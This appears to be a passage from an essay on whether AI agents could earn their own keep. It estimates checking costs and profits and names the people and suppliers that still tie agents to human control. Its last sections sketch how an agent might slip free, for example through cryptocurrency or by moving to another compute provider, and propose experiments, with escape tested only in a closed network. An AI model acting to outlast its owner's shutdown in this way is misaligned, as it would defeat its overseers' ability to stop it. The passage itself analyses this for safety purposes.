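If checking takes a person a fifth as long as doing the job, each attempt also needs eight hours of checking, which costs $1,200. A self-supporting agent could have another AI system check its work instead. The estimate assumes this checker would catch 45% of errors, rather than the 90% it would catch if its mistakes were independent of the agent's, because the two systems share blind spots.

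Out of 100 attempts, the agent would then deliver 50 good jobs and about 27 bad ones. More than a third of deliveries would be bad, so customers would have to check every one themselves. If each check cost them $1,200, they would spend about $1,860 on checking for each good job. To compete with a person whose work needs no checking, the agent could charge up to about $4,140 for each good job and nothing for bad ones. At that price, it would take in $207,000 and spend about $70,000 on computing, plus the cost of the checker.

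The work would therefore be profitable, with an estimated income for the agent of $2 million to $3 million a year. That estimate seems much too high, because any customer or rival company could rent the same model for the same $704. Competition would push the price of the work down towards the cost of computing and checking. A company could also use human staff to find customers and catch mistakes, while the agent would have to pay for that help or do without it.

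Unlike a company, the agent wouldn't owe anybody wages or dividends, so it could survive on a profit too small to interest investors. It could also buy access to better models as developers released them. But a very small profit would leave it little to spend on its own aims, and it could go out of business if a better model made its service obsolete before it could afford to upgrade.

### What still ties agents to people

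Luna's founders signed its lease and supplied its card, so its landlord and bank could always deal with the founders. The A-corp, a legal entity for AI agents, is still a proposal. An agent could hold cryptocurrency without a bank, since that requires only a secret key, but it would still need suppliers that accept the currency.

An agent would also need a model and somewhere to run it. Anthropic could refuse to serve an agent based on Claude. The developer couldn't cut off an agent based on a freely available model, but the owner of the computers it runs on could. The agent might move to another provider if it had enough warning and money. Needing people for physical work is less of a limit, because an agent can hire them. Luna, for example, could pay someone $22 an hour to unlock its shop.

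Researchers could test whether agents can support themselves by giving 100 of them $10,000 each and no further money or unpaid help. Each agent would have to pay market prices for computing, premises and human labour, and find customers with no connection to the experiment. After a year, outside auditors would count how many were still in business and could return the original $10,000. Using many agents would help separate skill from luck, and researchers could learn from the failures whether finding customers was harder than doing the work. Each agent would still need a legally responsible owner who could shut it down.

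Testing for independence would be more dangerous, because success would mean nobody could stop the agent. Researchers could test this safely only on a closed network with simulated money and suppliers, where they could cut the power. In the outside world, the clearest sign of independence would be an agent that kept buying computing time with its own earnings after its owner had closed its accounts and asked its suppliers to cut it off.
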